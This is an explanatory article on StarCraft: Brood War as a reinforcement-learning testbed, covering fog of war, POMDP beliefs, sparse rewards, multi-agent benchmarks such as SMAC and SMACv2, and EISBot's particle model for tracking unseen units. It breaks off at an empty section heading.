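# StarCraft: Brood War as a reinforcement learning testbed: partial observability, fog of war and sparse rewards

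## The game as a learning problem

StarCraft: Brood War is a real-time strategy game for personal computers. Blizzard Entertainment released it in December 1998 as an expansion of StarCraft, and it became a professional sport in South Korea. In the usual competitive form, two players each build a base and an army on the same map and try to destroy what the other has built. According to *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, academic work on the game began to grow quickly in 2009, when programmers gained an interface that let their software play it. Programs that play without a human are called bots.

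Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, collects numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. This is hard in Brood War because the agent sees only part of the game at any moment and finds out whether its choices were good mainly by winning or losing many minutes later.

### How a game runs

Each player starts with one main building and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, combat units and research that improves those units. Some buildings mainly unlock others, so a strong unit may take several minutes of preparation. Because all spending draws on the same resources, a player who attacks in the first minutes gives up income for surprise, while one who opens a second mining base early is weaker at first but has more income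 later. Good players therefore scout, sending a worker or a cheap unit to see what the enemy is doing, and adjust their plans. When armies meet, each player steers units one by one, pulling back the damaged ones and concentrating fire. The game ends when one side has lost all its buildings or gives up.

Each player chooses one of three factions, or "races". *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) describes the Terrans as versatile, the Protoss as slow and expensive to produce but strong, and the Zerg as cheap, weak and quick to multiply. Each race has its own 30 to 35 types of units and buildings.

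Players also divide their work into macro and micro. Macro is the choice of what to build, research and attack; micro is the control of individual units. A build order, a planned sequence of buildings, units and upgrades that carries out a strategy, is part of macro. Ontañón and colleagues give rough time scales of about three minutes for a change of strategy, 30 seconds for a change of tactics and one second for a change in what a single unit does. They place the most uncertainty in strategy. A player in a skirmish can see most of the relevant facts on the screen, but many of the facts that matter in choosing a build order are in the other player's base.

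Brood War runs in real time. At the Fastest speed setting, the engine advances the game 23.81 frames a second, according to StarCraft AI's *BWAPI and BWMirror (Java)*, a guide for bot programmers. That leaves 42 milliseconds between frames, and the game advances whether or not the player has given any orders. In a single frame a player may command hundreds of units, and many orders take time to complete. The engine also adds randomness by changing the wait between two shots by between −1 and +2 frames, according to bwapi-lua's *BWAPI.Unit*, a reference page for programmers who write bots in Lua.

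### What the fog hides

Under the fog of war, players see enemy units only where their own units or buildings currently have sight. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin et al., 2018) defines a partial observation as all of the player's own units, plus the enemy and neutral units within sight range of them. The sight range of each of the player's units depends on its type.

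A player sees no enemies on unexplored ground. Ground that a unit has visited and left is more misleading, because the player remembers what was there before. In *StarCraft bots*, Jay describes a professional game from 2009 in which outdated information decided the result. The Protoss player Horang2 sent a worker into the base of his Terran opponent, Light, very early and hid it in the east. A Terran soldier checked the north of the base and correctly found it empty. The worker then moved north and put up buildings where the soldier had just been, and Horang2 won easily.

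Units on low ground also cannot see onto high ground, so a player whose army stands at the foot of a ramp cannot tell what is at the top. Cloaked units and units burrowed in the ground stay hidden even within the field of view, unless a detector (a unit or building that can reveal them) is nearby. Protoss players can also create hallucinations, false copies of units that pass for real ones.

Some hidden information does not appear on the map at all. A player never sees how much minerals and gas the opponent has, or which research the opponent has started or finished, and has to infer both from the buildings and units that scouts find. If the opponent lets the game pick a random faction, the player also doesn't know which faction it is until first contact.

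On many maps the opponent's starting position is unknown as well. *StarCraft Bots and Competitions*, by Churchill, Preuss and colleagues, lists the ten maps used from 2011 in one of the main bot contests, held at the AIIDE conference. Three of the maps have two starting positions, two have three, and five have four. A player can infer the opponent's position from their own on the maps with two, but has to scout for it on the other seven.

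According to Ontañón and colleagues, good scouting can reduce a player's uncertainty about what exists, but for uncertainty about what the opponent will do next, the player can only build a sensible model of the opponent. The fog also limits what the opponent can see. *STARDATA* (2017), which introduced a large collection of recorded games for research, lists three tasks that the fog creates: reconstructing the complete state from partial observations, controlling what is observable, and hiding one's own strategy.

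### What a bot sees

The Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI) is a free framework that lets a bot read the game state and give orders. By default, it supplies only the visible part of the state, so a bot cannot read information on units that have gone back into the fog.

When a bot checks whether an enemy unit exists, BWAPI returns "false" for any unit out of sight, whether it is alive or dead. BWAPI reports a unit's destruction only if it happened in view. The opponent's minerals and gas read as 0, according to bwapi-lua's *Player*, and the count of the opponent's units includes only visible ones. A bot that takes these values literally could mistake an unseen opponent for one with no resources or army. BWAPI tracks visibility and detection separately, so a cloaked unit can be visible but undetected, in which case the bot cannot target it. The initial positions of mineral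 fields stay available throughout the game. The programmer must write the bot to store anything else it needs to remember about the enemy.

The CompleteMapInformation setting, defined in bwapi-lua's *Flag*, gives a bot information about all units on the map, not just the visible ones. According to BWAPI's unit reference, enabling it makes the existence check accurate for every unit, notifies the bot of every unit's death, and lets it tell enemy hallucinations from real units. This removes the fog of war but does not reveal the opponent's plans. Tournament software can forbid the setting, and BWAPI announces changed defaults when a match begins.

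Researchers can make good use of the switch that removes the fog of war, for instance to provide correct answers when training a model to infer hidden units. But a bot's win rate with the switch on doesn't measure how well it plays under fog. The first AIIDE contest, in 2010, included a category without fog, played on a single known map and with Protoss only. Churchill and colleagues report that the winner, MimicBot, copied its opponent's build order and took an economic advantage wherever it could. Under fog, a bot would have to scout its opponent's build order before copying it.

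Researchers can also run bots without Blizzard's program by using OpenBW, an open-source reimplementation of the Brood War engine. The same question about visible and hidden state applies to OpenBW.

### Choosing without seeing the state

Partial observability is the condition in which an agent's current observation does not determine the true state of the game. The standard mathematical model of acting under this condition is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ):

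- S is the set of states. A state of Brood War covers everything that both players own, where it stands and what it is doing.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the game moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the reward. In the plainest version it is 1 at the moment of winning and 0 at every other moment, including a loss.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
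- O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The rules of sight make this nearly certain for each state, but a great many states produce the same observation.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts now.

The POMDP tuple has no entry for the opponent, so a POMDP model of Brood War includes the opponent's behaviour in the transition function T. This works if the opponent follows a fixed policy. If the opponent adapts, T changes, and behaviour that the agent learned earlier may stop working.

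Since the agent does not know the state, it can hold a belief: a probability distribution b over the possible hidden states, given everything observed so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum uses the rules of the game to project the old belief one step forward. The factor O then gives less weight to states in which the agent would have been unlikely to see what it saw, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

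A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In a POMDP, its input must be the belief or the whole history of observations. A Q-value is the result an agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. With the reward above and γ = 1, the Q-value is the chance of winning.

An invented example shows why the current observation is not enough to choose the best action. Suppose 40 percent of opponents secretly prepare an air attack, and the player must decide whether to build air defences. With defences, the player wins 60 percent of games against an air attack and 45 percent otherwise. Without them, the figures are 20 and 60 percent. If the player's belief that an air attack is coming is 0.4, the Q-values are 0.51 for building defences and 0.44 for not building them. Now a scout runs through half of the enemy base and sees no building that would reveal an air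 attack. If there was such a building, the scout had an even chance of finding it, so the belief falls to 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.25. The Q-values become about 0.49 and 0.50, making it slightly better not to build defences. If the scout then dies, the screen may look the same as if the player had never scouted, so the player must remember what the scout saw to make the better choice.

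Jay saw the crude form of this failure in tournament games around 2015. Protoss units ran into long-range tank fire, retreated, lost sight of the tanks, and ran back into range. Units following a rule based only on visible tanks will repeat this indefinitely. A player who remembers the tanks must still consider that they may have moved.

Exact beliefs are out of reach in a game of this size. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a study of game-playing methods for military simulations, notes that an agent formally has to track every state that the unseen part could be in, and that practical algorithms for large POMDPs usually sample from an estimate instead. Neural networks offer another substitute. A long short-term memory layer, or LSTM, carries information from earlier observations forward in a list of numbers, c, which it updates at every step:

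cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

Here gₜ is new content computed from the latest observation and the layer's previous output, and fₜ and iₜ are gates between 0 and 1. The layer keeps an old memory when fₜ is near 1 and erases it when fₜ is near 0, while iₜ controls how much new content is added. The network learns how to set the gates during training. Synnaeve and colleagues used such layers in their model of units hidden by the fog because events from minutes ago are relevant to what the fog hides now.

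An LSTM can store information from past observations, but its internal state is not guaranteed to represent a correct belief about the game. It retains whatever helped with the training objective, and if that objective is only the final result of the game, the training signal for retaining a particular scouting report is weak. *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (2018), a study of a bot that picks among build orders, therefore adds a second training task, estimating the hidden state of the game.

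### One result for a whole game

Even an agent that saw everything would have little feedback to learn from, because each game gives only one final result. A 20-minute game at 24 frames a second has 28,800 frames. Synnaeve and colleagues use a figure of about 350 actions a minute for top human players, or 7,000 in such a game. A bot that reconsiders its macro plan every three to five seconds makes about 250 to 400 macro decisions. The reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere, and the agent has to work out which earlier decisions caused the result, a problem called credit assignment.

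A win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, or about 0.003 bits for each of 300 decisions.

Measuring the effect of a single decision can take thousands of games. Suppose one opening wins 50 percent of games and another wins 52 percent. To detect that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, a researcher needs about 9,800 games with each opening. At normal speed and 20 minutes a game, one machine would need about nine months to play them. A ten-point difference takes fewer than 400 games with each opening. These figures assume that the rest of the bot stays fixed. A learning agent has to judge hundreds of decisions together, and the value of each one changes as the agent's play changes.

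Hidden information makes the reward signal even noisier. A player may lose after sensibly guarding against an air attack that never comes, or win by luck after ignoring the danger. To an agent that sees only what its own side can see, these results can look like evidence that guarding against the attack was a mistake.

Discounting then weakens what is left. Many algorithms value a decision by the sum of later rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. If the only reward comes at the end, the sum reduces to the final result times γ raised to the number of steps still to go. The weight that reaches the first decision of a 20-minute game depends heavily on γ and on what counts as a step:

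| Discount factor γ | First of 300 macro decisions | First of 28,800 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 2 × 10^−126 |
| 0.999 | 0.74 | 3 × 10^−13 |
| 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

With γ = 0.99 and one step per macro decision, an opening that raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points changes the first Q-value by only 0.005. Ordinary errors in a neural network's estimates can easily exceed that difference. With one step per frame, the same discount makes the difference too small for a computer to use.

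Since every game ends, a designer can set γ to 1, which removes the shrinkage. Every decision in a won game then receives the same credit, including blunders, so the agent needs many games to tell good decisions from bad ones. Judging by the two columns, deciding less often helps more, but it slows the agent's reactions. Designers can also add intermediate rewards (reward shaping), as discussed later with the bot LastOrder.

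### How large the game is

Papers about StarCraft often cite enormous state counts but tend to leave out the assumptions behind them. The figure of 10^1685 possible states usually goes back to a survey by Ontañón and colleagues. They took 400 units on a map of 128 × 128 positions and let each unit stand anywhere, which gives 16,384^400, or roughly 10^1685. The count covers only locations and leaves out health, energy and current orders. It also depends on the size of the grid squares. Each position is a square 32 pixels wide, but the game's grid of walkable ground uses squares 8 pixels wide, for which the same formula gives about 10^2167. The survey puts chess at around 10^50 states and Go at around 10^170. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, repeats the survey's figure of 10^1685 and calls it a conservative estimate.

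Ontañón and colleagues assume about ten possible actions per unit and 50 to 200 units under a player's control, which gives 10^50 to 10^200 combinations of actions per frame. A typical 25-minute game has 36,000 frames, so the number of possible sequences of actions is between 10^(1.8 million) and 10^(7.2 million).

In an appendix, Synnaeve and colleagues estimate the number of possible games by assuming 25 distinct actions for each of 50 units over 21,600 frames, or 15 minutes. This gives 25^(50 × 21,600), or about 10^(1.5 million), a little below the survey's range.

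The paper's appendix miscounts the possible states. It gives each unit 15 continuous properties, sorted into 100 bins each, and 50 yes-or-no properties, which makes about 10^45 states per unit. With 50 units on each side, the total should be about (10^45)^100, or 10^4500. The appendix swaps the base and exponent and prints 100^(10^45), which is far larger.

These sizes rule out any method that lists states one by one, such as a complete table of Q-values or an exact belief, but they don't measure how hard it is to play well. Many of the states are improbable or unreachable, as Synnaeve and colleagues note, and two states that differ by a few pixels rarely call for different strategies. Practical systems shrink the problem first. Synnaeve and colleagues, for example, predicted only how many units of each type stand in each coarse square of the map, which comes to 58,880 numbers per frame on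 the largest maps.

### Six match-ups, or nine

A match-up is the pairing of the two players' factions. Three factions give six unordered match-ups: three mirrors, such as Zerg against Zerg, and three mixed pairings. Counting which faction the player controls gives nine, because playing Zerg against Terran is a different task from playing Terran against Zerg. Each faction has its own units, buildings and timings, so an opening that is safe against one opponent can lose outright to another, and the signs worth scouting for also differ. The value of information varies by match-up too. Synnaeve and colleagues did not test their Zerg bot against Zerg opponents because, they argued, most such games depend much more on execution than on modelling the opponent.

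## Learning small battles with little fog and frequent reward

Researchers first applied deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network supplies the policy or the Q-values, to Brood War in 2016, using small battles. They left out the economy, build orders and scouting, gave each side a ready-made army, and ended the episode when one army was dead.

*TorchCraft* (Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues, 2016) described the software that made such experiments practical. TorchCraft connects Brood War to Torch, then a common framework for training neural networks. A small server inside the running game sends the learning program a structured list of units, with their positions, hit points, shields and weapon ranges, and receives orders in return. Researchers therefore did not have to train a network to recognise units on the screen. The game and the program also run in lockstep, so a slow network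 does not miss its turn as it would in live play.

### Full view and constant feedback

In *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*, Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues (2016) trained agents on four battles. Two used only Marines, the basic Terran foot soldiers, with five against five in one and 15 against 16 in the other. In the third, each side had two Dragoons, which shoot, and three Zealots, which fight hand to hand. The fourth set 15 Wraiths, a Terran aircraft, against 17. A single program commanded every unit on one side, while the game's built-in AI attacked with the other.

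The paper states that "we avoid the difficulty of imperfect information". The agent received the position, health and current target of every unit on both sides, a view at least as complete as BWAPI's complete-map setting gives. It gave orders every nine frames, about 2.6 times a second, and received a reward each time, so it did not have to wait long for a result. A battle lasted tens of seconds, and a 30-second fight contained about 80 decisions.

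The number of possible orders was still a difficulty. With 16 enemies alive, each unit could move in eight directions, stay put or attack any enemy, which makes 24 or 25 choices. Using the paper's figure of 24, 15 units have 24^15, or about 5 × 10^20, possible combinations of orders.

Usunier and colleagues had the program choose orders for one unit at a time. It picks a unit at random, scores its possible orders and fixes the best one. It then moves to the next unit and scores that unit's orders given those already fixed. This needs about 15 × 24 = 360 scores per decision. Since the game receives all the orders together, the sequence in which they are chosen does not affect the reward. An optimal policy for the one-by-one problem is therefore also optimal for the original problem, provided the network can represent it.

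The reward r was the damage dealt minus the damage taken since the last decision. The possible totals shrink as units die, so the opening seconds would dominate the learning. To prevent this, Usunier and colleagues scaled the future reward n by the size of the armies, z, working backwards from the end of the battle:

nₜ = (rₜ₊₁ + zₜ₊₁ · nₜ₊₁) / zₜ

Exploration was the harder problem. Standard methods explore by trying random actions, but an army whose units keep acting randomly stops working together before it learns anything useful. If each of 15 units acts randomly 10 percent of the time, at least one does so in 79 percent of decisions.

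The paper's alternative was to change the policy slightly and then follow the changed version for a whole battle. The network turns each situation s and possible order c into a list of numbers, Ψ(s, c), and the policy picks the order with the highest score w · Ψ(s, c), where w is a list of weights. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Fight the whole battle with the weights w + δu, where δ is a small constant.
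3. Move w towards u if the battle went well by the damage count, and away from u if it went badly.
4. Adjust the rest of the network with an approximate gradient derived from the same result.

The last step is a heuristic that the paper only partly justifies. The whole method is called "zero-order" because it estimates the gradient for w from results alone.

The baselines were Q-learning with a deep network, REINFORCE (a method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them) and several hand-written rules, such as attacking the closest enemy. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test battles won. In the "no orders" column, the built-in AI controlled both sides.

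| Battle | No orders | Best hand-written rule | Q-learning | REINFORCE | Zero-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots each | 49 | 83 | 61 | 69 | 90 |
| 5 Marines against 5 | 84 | 96 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| 15 Marines against 16 | 81 | 81 | 13 | 19 | 79 |
| 15 Wraiths against 17 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 49 |

The zero-order method clearly beat the other learning methods on the larger battles. It won 79 percent of the battles with 15 Marines, but giving no orders did just as well. The Wraith battle is better evidence of learning, because the method won 49 percent of the time and the best rule won 20 percent. According to the paper, a human expert wins all of these battles.

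A Wraith needs six hits to destroy another, so 15 Wraiths firing at one target waste nine shots. The REINFORCE agent concentrated its fire this way. The zero-order agent learned to spread its fire, though it still assigned more than six Wraiths to a target. None of the models that Usunier and colleagues tried learned to pull a badly damaged unit out of the fight.

The policies transferred unevenly to other army sizes. The policy trained with 15 Marines against 16 won only 17 percent of battles with 18 against 20, while giving no orders won 63 percent. The Wraith policy won 76 percent at 18 against 20, compared with 71 percent for the best rule. Every test used the same built-in AI as the opponent, so the results are weak evidence of how the policies would do against other opponents.

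### Separate units and a critic with a wider view

The following year, *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) brought back some hidden information by replacing the single controller with a separate agent for each unit and limiting each agent's view to the firing range of ranged units. Each agent had a recurrent layer, similar to an LSTM, to retain information about what had gone out of view. Both sides had the same small army in each battle: three Marines, five Marines, five Wraiths, or two Dragoons with three Zealots.

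Each episode was again one short battle, and feedback stayed frequent. Every seven frames, all the agents received the same reward, equal to the damage dealt minus half the damage taken, plus 10 points for each kill. A win added 200 points and the team's remaining health.

A shared reward creates a credit assignment problem among the units. If one Marine fires well while another wanders off, both receive the same reward. The paper's method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), handles this with an actor-critic design. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good the actor's choices were. Because the critic is needed only during training, it can use the true state of the whole battle, while each actor uses only its own unit's history. AlphaStar, a later StarCraft II agent, also used privileged information in training.

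For each unit a, COMA computes an advantage, which measures how much better the chosen action was than that unit's usual behaviour:

Aᵃ(s, **u**) = Q(s, **u**) − Σᵥ πᵃ(v | τᵃ) · Q(s, (**u**⁻ᵃ, v))

Here s is the true state, **u** is the set of all units' actions, and **u**⁻ᵃ is that set without unit a's action. The sum runs over every action v that unit a could have taken, with each term weighted by the probability πᵃ that the unit's policy gives to v after its own history τᵃ. This sum is the counterfactual baseline, which is the expected result if unit a had acted as it usually does and the other units' actions had stayed the same.

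Take an invented case with two Marines, A and B, each of which can attack or retreat. The critic's Q-values are:

| | B attacks | B retreats |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 10 | 6 |
| A retreats | 5 | 1 |

Under their policies, A attacks half the time and B attacks 75 percent of the time. Here A attacks and B retreats, and this pair of actions has a Q-value of 6.

- For A, the baseline holds B's retreat fixed: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. A's advantage is 6 − 3.5 = +2.5.
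- For B, the baseline holds A's attack fixed: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. B's advantage is 6 − 9 = −3.

Training makes A's attack more likely and B's retreat less likely. An ordinary baseline, the average over both policies, would be 6.5 and give both Marines an advantage of −0.5, so A would learn to attack less because of B's mistake.

An older technique, difference rewards, also compares a unit's action with an alternative, but usually has to simulate the alternative. Researchers could not reset Brood War to an arbitrary state and replay it, so COMA uses the critic to estimate the alternative's value. The critic takes the other units' actions as input and returns one value for each action the unit could take. With five units and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs instead of 100,000. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient, because the baseline does not depend on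 the action the unit chose.

Foerster and colleagues ran each method 35 times, and the table gives the win percentages. Under the rule, units ran forward and concentrated fire on one enemy at a time.

| Battle (each side) | Rule, short sight | Better independent critic | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA, average | COMA, best | Rule, full view | Zero-order, full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
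| 3 Marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 | 98 | 74 | – |
| 5 Marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| 5 Wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 | 98 | 82 | 74 |
| 2 Dragoons, 3 Zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 | 65 | 68 | 90 |

COMA had the best average among the learning methods in all four battles. Its lead over a central critic with an ordinary baseline was 4 to 10 points, but the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap in every battle except the one with five Wraiths. Giving the critic the full state seems to have mattered more in some battles, most clearly with three Marines. In the mixed battle, COMA's average was below the simple rule's.

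The paper calls its best agents competitive with controllers that had a full view. That is true for the Marines, but not for the mixed battle, where the zero-order method won 90 percent of games and the paper's best agent won 65 percent. The Wraith comparison unfairly favours COMA, because the zero-order policy had trained on a larger battle.

With five Marines, the rule's win rate fell from 98 to 66 percent when Foerster and colleagues shortened the units' sight. Partial observability may not explain the whole drop, because the change also stopped units from walking into range by themselves when told to attack a distant enemy. Agents could also waste orders on dead enemies, which they could not tell from enemies out of range. The experiment does not separate the three effects.

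The restriction also differs from Brood War's fog of war, where all of a player's units share vision. In COMA's battles, a Marine had no access to what the Marine beside it could see, and there was no enemy base or build order to discover.

### From Brood War to StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of battle into a standard benchmark, SMAC, and moved it to StarCraft II. SMAC has 22 battles against the built-in AI. Each unit has its own agent, which sees to a distance of 9 and can shoot to a distance of 6. An episode is one battle with a time limit. Agents receive a reward at every step for damage, with bonuses for kills and for winning. SMAC also has a sparse setting that gives only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but all the experiments in the paper used the frequent rewards.

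The strongest method in 2019 was QMIX. It learns a separate value function for each unit and combines them so that the team's value never falls when one unit's value rises. Each unit can then pick its own best action, and together these actions also maximize the team's estimated value. After 10 million steps of training, QMIX had a median win rate of at least 95 percent in ten of the 22 battles and made little or no progress in five. COMA had a median win rate of zero in 14 of the battles.

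One of the failures shows that frequent reward can mislead agents. In "corridor", six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, which are small, fast Zerg units. The Zealots should first retreat to a narrow passage where the enemy cannot surround them. The agents stayed in the open and collected the reward for doing damage. They never found the passage, which would have helped them only later.

### Policies that see only the time step

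By 2022, newer algorithms were winning nearly every battle in most SMAC scenarios. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether the agents needed to observe the battle. They trained policies that received only the unit's identity number and the current time step. Such an "open-loop" policy has no information on allies or enemies, so it can only play back a memorised schedule of orders.

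If every battle starts the same way and the same orders always have the same effects, some fixed sequence of orders is optimal, and an agent that follows it doesn't need observations.

Ellis and colleagues trained policies with QMIX and with MAPPO, an actor-critic method with a central critic. With MAPPO, open-loop policies matched normal ones in several battles, including one with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side. In others, such as 27 Marines against 30, they did clearly worse but still won often. Open-loop policies failed under both methods in only four battles.

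These policies received some information about enemy positions. According to an appendix, they kept SMAC's list of currently allowed actions, which includes an attack on an enemy only when that enemy is in range. They had no access to health, distances or unit types, but still won many battles.

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues trained a network to reproduce QMIX's Q-values with all information about the units blanked out. Its typical error was 5 to 10 percent of the average Q-value for most of the battle and about 15 percent at the peak, so the network could predict most of the Q-value from elapsed time alone.

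A high SMAC score therefore does not show that an agent can cope with partial observability, though it may reflect skill at finding good sequences of orders. It is unclear how far the same problem affects the Brood War battles of 2016 and 2017. Those battles also set fixed armies against one scripted opponent, but Brood War's random firing delays make it harder to replay a sequence of orders with exactly the same results.

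*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls a critic based only on the true state, such as COMA's, incorrect under partial observability. Agents act on their histories, and histories that left them knowing different things can lead to the same state. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such critics still do well on SMAC because histories that lead to the same state usually have about the same value there, so ignoring them does little harm. Ignoring histories should do more harm in a task where scouting matters.

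### Adding randomness, then hidden information

SMACv2, the revised benchmark, draws each team at random from three unit types per race. It also varies the starting positions, so that in some battles the armies face each other as mirror images and in others the enemies surround the agents' team. Sight and attack ranges, which were uniform in SMAC, now match those of the real units, apart from a minimum attack range. *HiComm* (2026) notes that the frequent battle reward stayed the same.

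Open-loop policies failed on every SMACv2 map. Normal agents won about half of the battles between equal armies and very few of those with 20 units against 23. Agents now had to respond to what they saw, but the information hidden from them could still be unimportant. In *AgentMixer* (2024), SMACv2 agents that received the full state even during testing did about as well as ordinary agents. If the full state doesn't help, the benchmark can hardly measure how well agents cope without it.

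Ellis and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They call partial observability meaningful when one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choices, but the other agent doesn't know it and can't infer it. SMAC has little meaningful partial observability because units fight close together and see further than they shoot.

Their "extended partial observability" challenge therefore hides enemies artificially. The first agent to see an enemy can keep seeing it as usual. A single random draw for each teammate then decides whether it can see that enemy for the rest of the battle, with probability p that it can. The challenge also removes the revealing list of allowed actions. With six agents against five enemies, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps at p = 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0 and did about as badly at p = 0.5. Since only access to information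 changed, this comparison isolates its effect much better than COMA's shortened sight did. However, a teammate still knows the hidden facts, whereas a Brood War player must deal with facts that nobody on their side has seen.

Recent results are similar. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Abel and Storkey (2026) found that policies without memory matched those with memory in over half of the scenarios they examined across popular cooperative benchmarks. Researchers still use both versions of the StarCraft benchmark, SMAC and SMACv2. Most of the experiments in *Escaping Local Views* (2026) use these two and a simple foraging game.

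### Plans in place of reflexes

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the battles depend more on planning. Its 12 StarCraft II scenarios are based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military ruses. The maps measure at least 80 × 80 squares, compared with 32 × 32 in SMAC. Units can burrow, create hallucinations or ride in transports, and a team can often win by destroying a key building or surviving for a set time.

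In "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao", 14 enemies attack the agents' main building while the agents' seven Zealots stand too far away to save it. If the Zealots approach the enemy's base, a script sends the attackers back. They return in scattered groups that the Zealots can beat one at a time.

Hong and colleagues tested 21 learning algorithms with default settings. Nearly 80 percent of the pairings of algorithm and scenario ended without a win, and in four scenarios no algorithm won a battle. Some of these failures may be due to short training, since each run had two million steps, a fifth of the number used in SMAC's original experiments. In the Wei scenario, one algorithm won every test battle, another won 78 percent, a third won 1 percent and the other 18 won none.

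The agents sometimes won without finding the intended plan. In a scenario about a hidden advance, one algorithm won 93 percent of battles without using the stratagem. HLSMAC therefore also measures how units approach key targets, how much damage they do to them and how often they use special abilities. In a scenario about trapping enemies behind a movable barrier, human experts lowered and raised the barrier once, while the learning agents usually did so hundreds of times.

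HLSMAC keeps SMAC's observation format and frequent rewards. It mainly adds a required detour before the fight, which makes credit assignment harder because damage rewards provide little feedback on the opening moves. It adds less uncertainty about the opponent, because the script that calls the attackers home follows the same rule in every episode. An agent can learn that rule in training and never has to scout for it.

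## Estimating what the fog hides

In a full game of Brood War, one way to cope with the fog of war is to estimate the hidden part of the game separately and give the estimate to an otherwise ordinary bot. This avoids the sparse reward because a recorded game contains both what a player could see and what was hidden, so researchers can check the estimate at every moment instead of waiting for a win or a loss. It is less certain that a better estimate helps the bot win more games.

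### Tracking units that have left sight

The simplest estimate is memory: the bot assumes that each enemy unit is still where it last saw it. Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2011), in *A Particle Model for State Estimation in Real-Time Strategy Games*, refined this for their Protoss bot, EISBot. They started from the particle filter, a method from robotics that represents the belief about a target's position by a cloud of particles, each marking one possible position. Because many enemy units look identical, a bot that sees one again cannot tell which cloud to correct. Weber and colleagues therefore used a single particle for each unit and let it fade with time:

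1. When an enemy unit leaves sight, the bot creates a particle with weight 1 at the unit's last known position.
2. At every update, the particle moves along a fixed course.
3. Its weight falls by a fixed amount that depends on the class of unit.
4. The bot deletes the particle when the weight reaches zero or when the particle's position comes into view.

A particle's course is the sum of two velocities, one in the direction the unit was last moving and one towards the chokepoint (a narrow passage out of the area) closest to that line of movement. Against Zerg, the best settings for ground attackers were 5.35 pixels a second in the unit's last direction and 20.96 towards the chokepoint. For air attackers, the speed in the last direction was 31.57. Particles for buildings and workers never faded, while those for ground attackers lasted 22.22 seconds and those for air attackers 5.78.

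If eight Hydralisks, which are ranged Zerg ground units, walk out of sight, each particle's weight falls to 1 − 10/22.22 = 0.55 after ten seconds. EISBot then counts the group as a threat of 8 × 0.55 = 4.4 units. If both directions coincide, the particles have moved about 263 pixels by then.

In a proper belief, the eight Hydralisks still exist after ten seconds, so their probabilities should spread over more ground while the expected total stays at eight. When a scout finds the predicted spot empty, Bayes' rule shifts probability to places that are still out of sight, whereas EISBot drops the unit altogether. The particle model trades this consistency for computation light enough to run in every game cycle.

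To choose the speeds and decay rates, Weber and colleagues took ten expert games for each match-up and extracted the full state every five seconds. They divided each map into regions and measured the error as

error(t) = Σᵣ |p(r, t) − a(r, t)|

where p is the predicted number of enemy units in region r and a is the actual number. An automatic search then adjusted the parameters to reduce the average error. On the paper's accuracy scale, 0 means no memory at all and 1 means perfect tracking of every unit the player has ever seen. Remembering last known positions scored 0.669 and the tuned particles scored 0.739. The gain was largest in Zerg mirror games, from 0.357 to 0.544. In Terran games against Protoss, the two methods differed little in the first 12 minutes.

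EISBot used the particles to decide where to defend and attack. Weber and colleagues tested four versions of the bot, each with a different source of information, against six opponents: the game's built-in AI playing each race, and three bots from the 2010 AIIDE contest. Each version played 36 games.

| Information about unseen enemies | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| Last known positions | 24 of 36 (67%) |
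| Tuned particles | 28 of 36 (78%) |
| Complete view of the map | 24 of 36 (67%) |

The paper presents the particles as an improvement of over 10 percent, but the difference is four games. With 36 games per version, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so chance could easily produce an 11-point gap.

The version with a complete view did no better than the one with no memory. Weber and colleagues think this is because the complete-view version did not need to scout, so it sent no scouts. In the other versions, scouts also distracted the opponent, for instance by drawing off early attacks. The versions therefore differed in behaviour as well as in information.

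### What a scout failed to see

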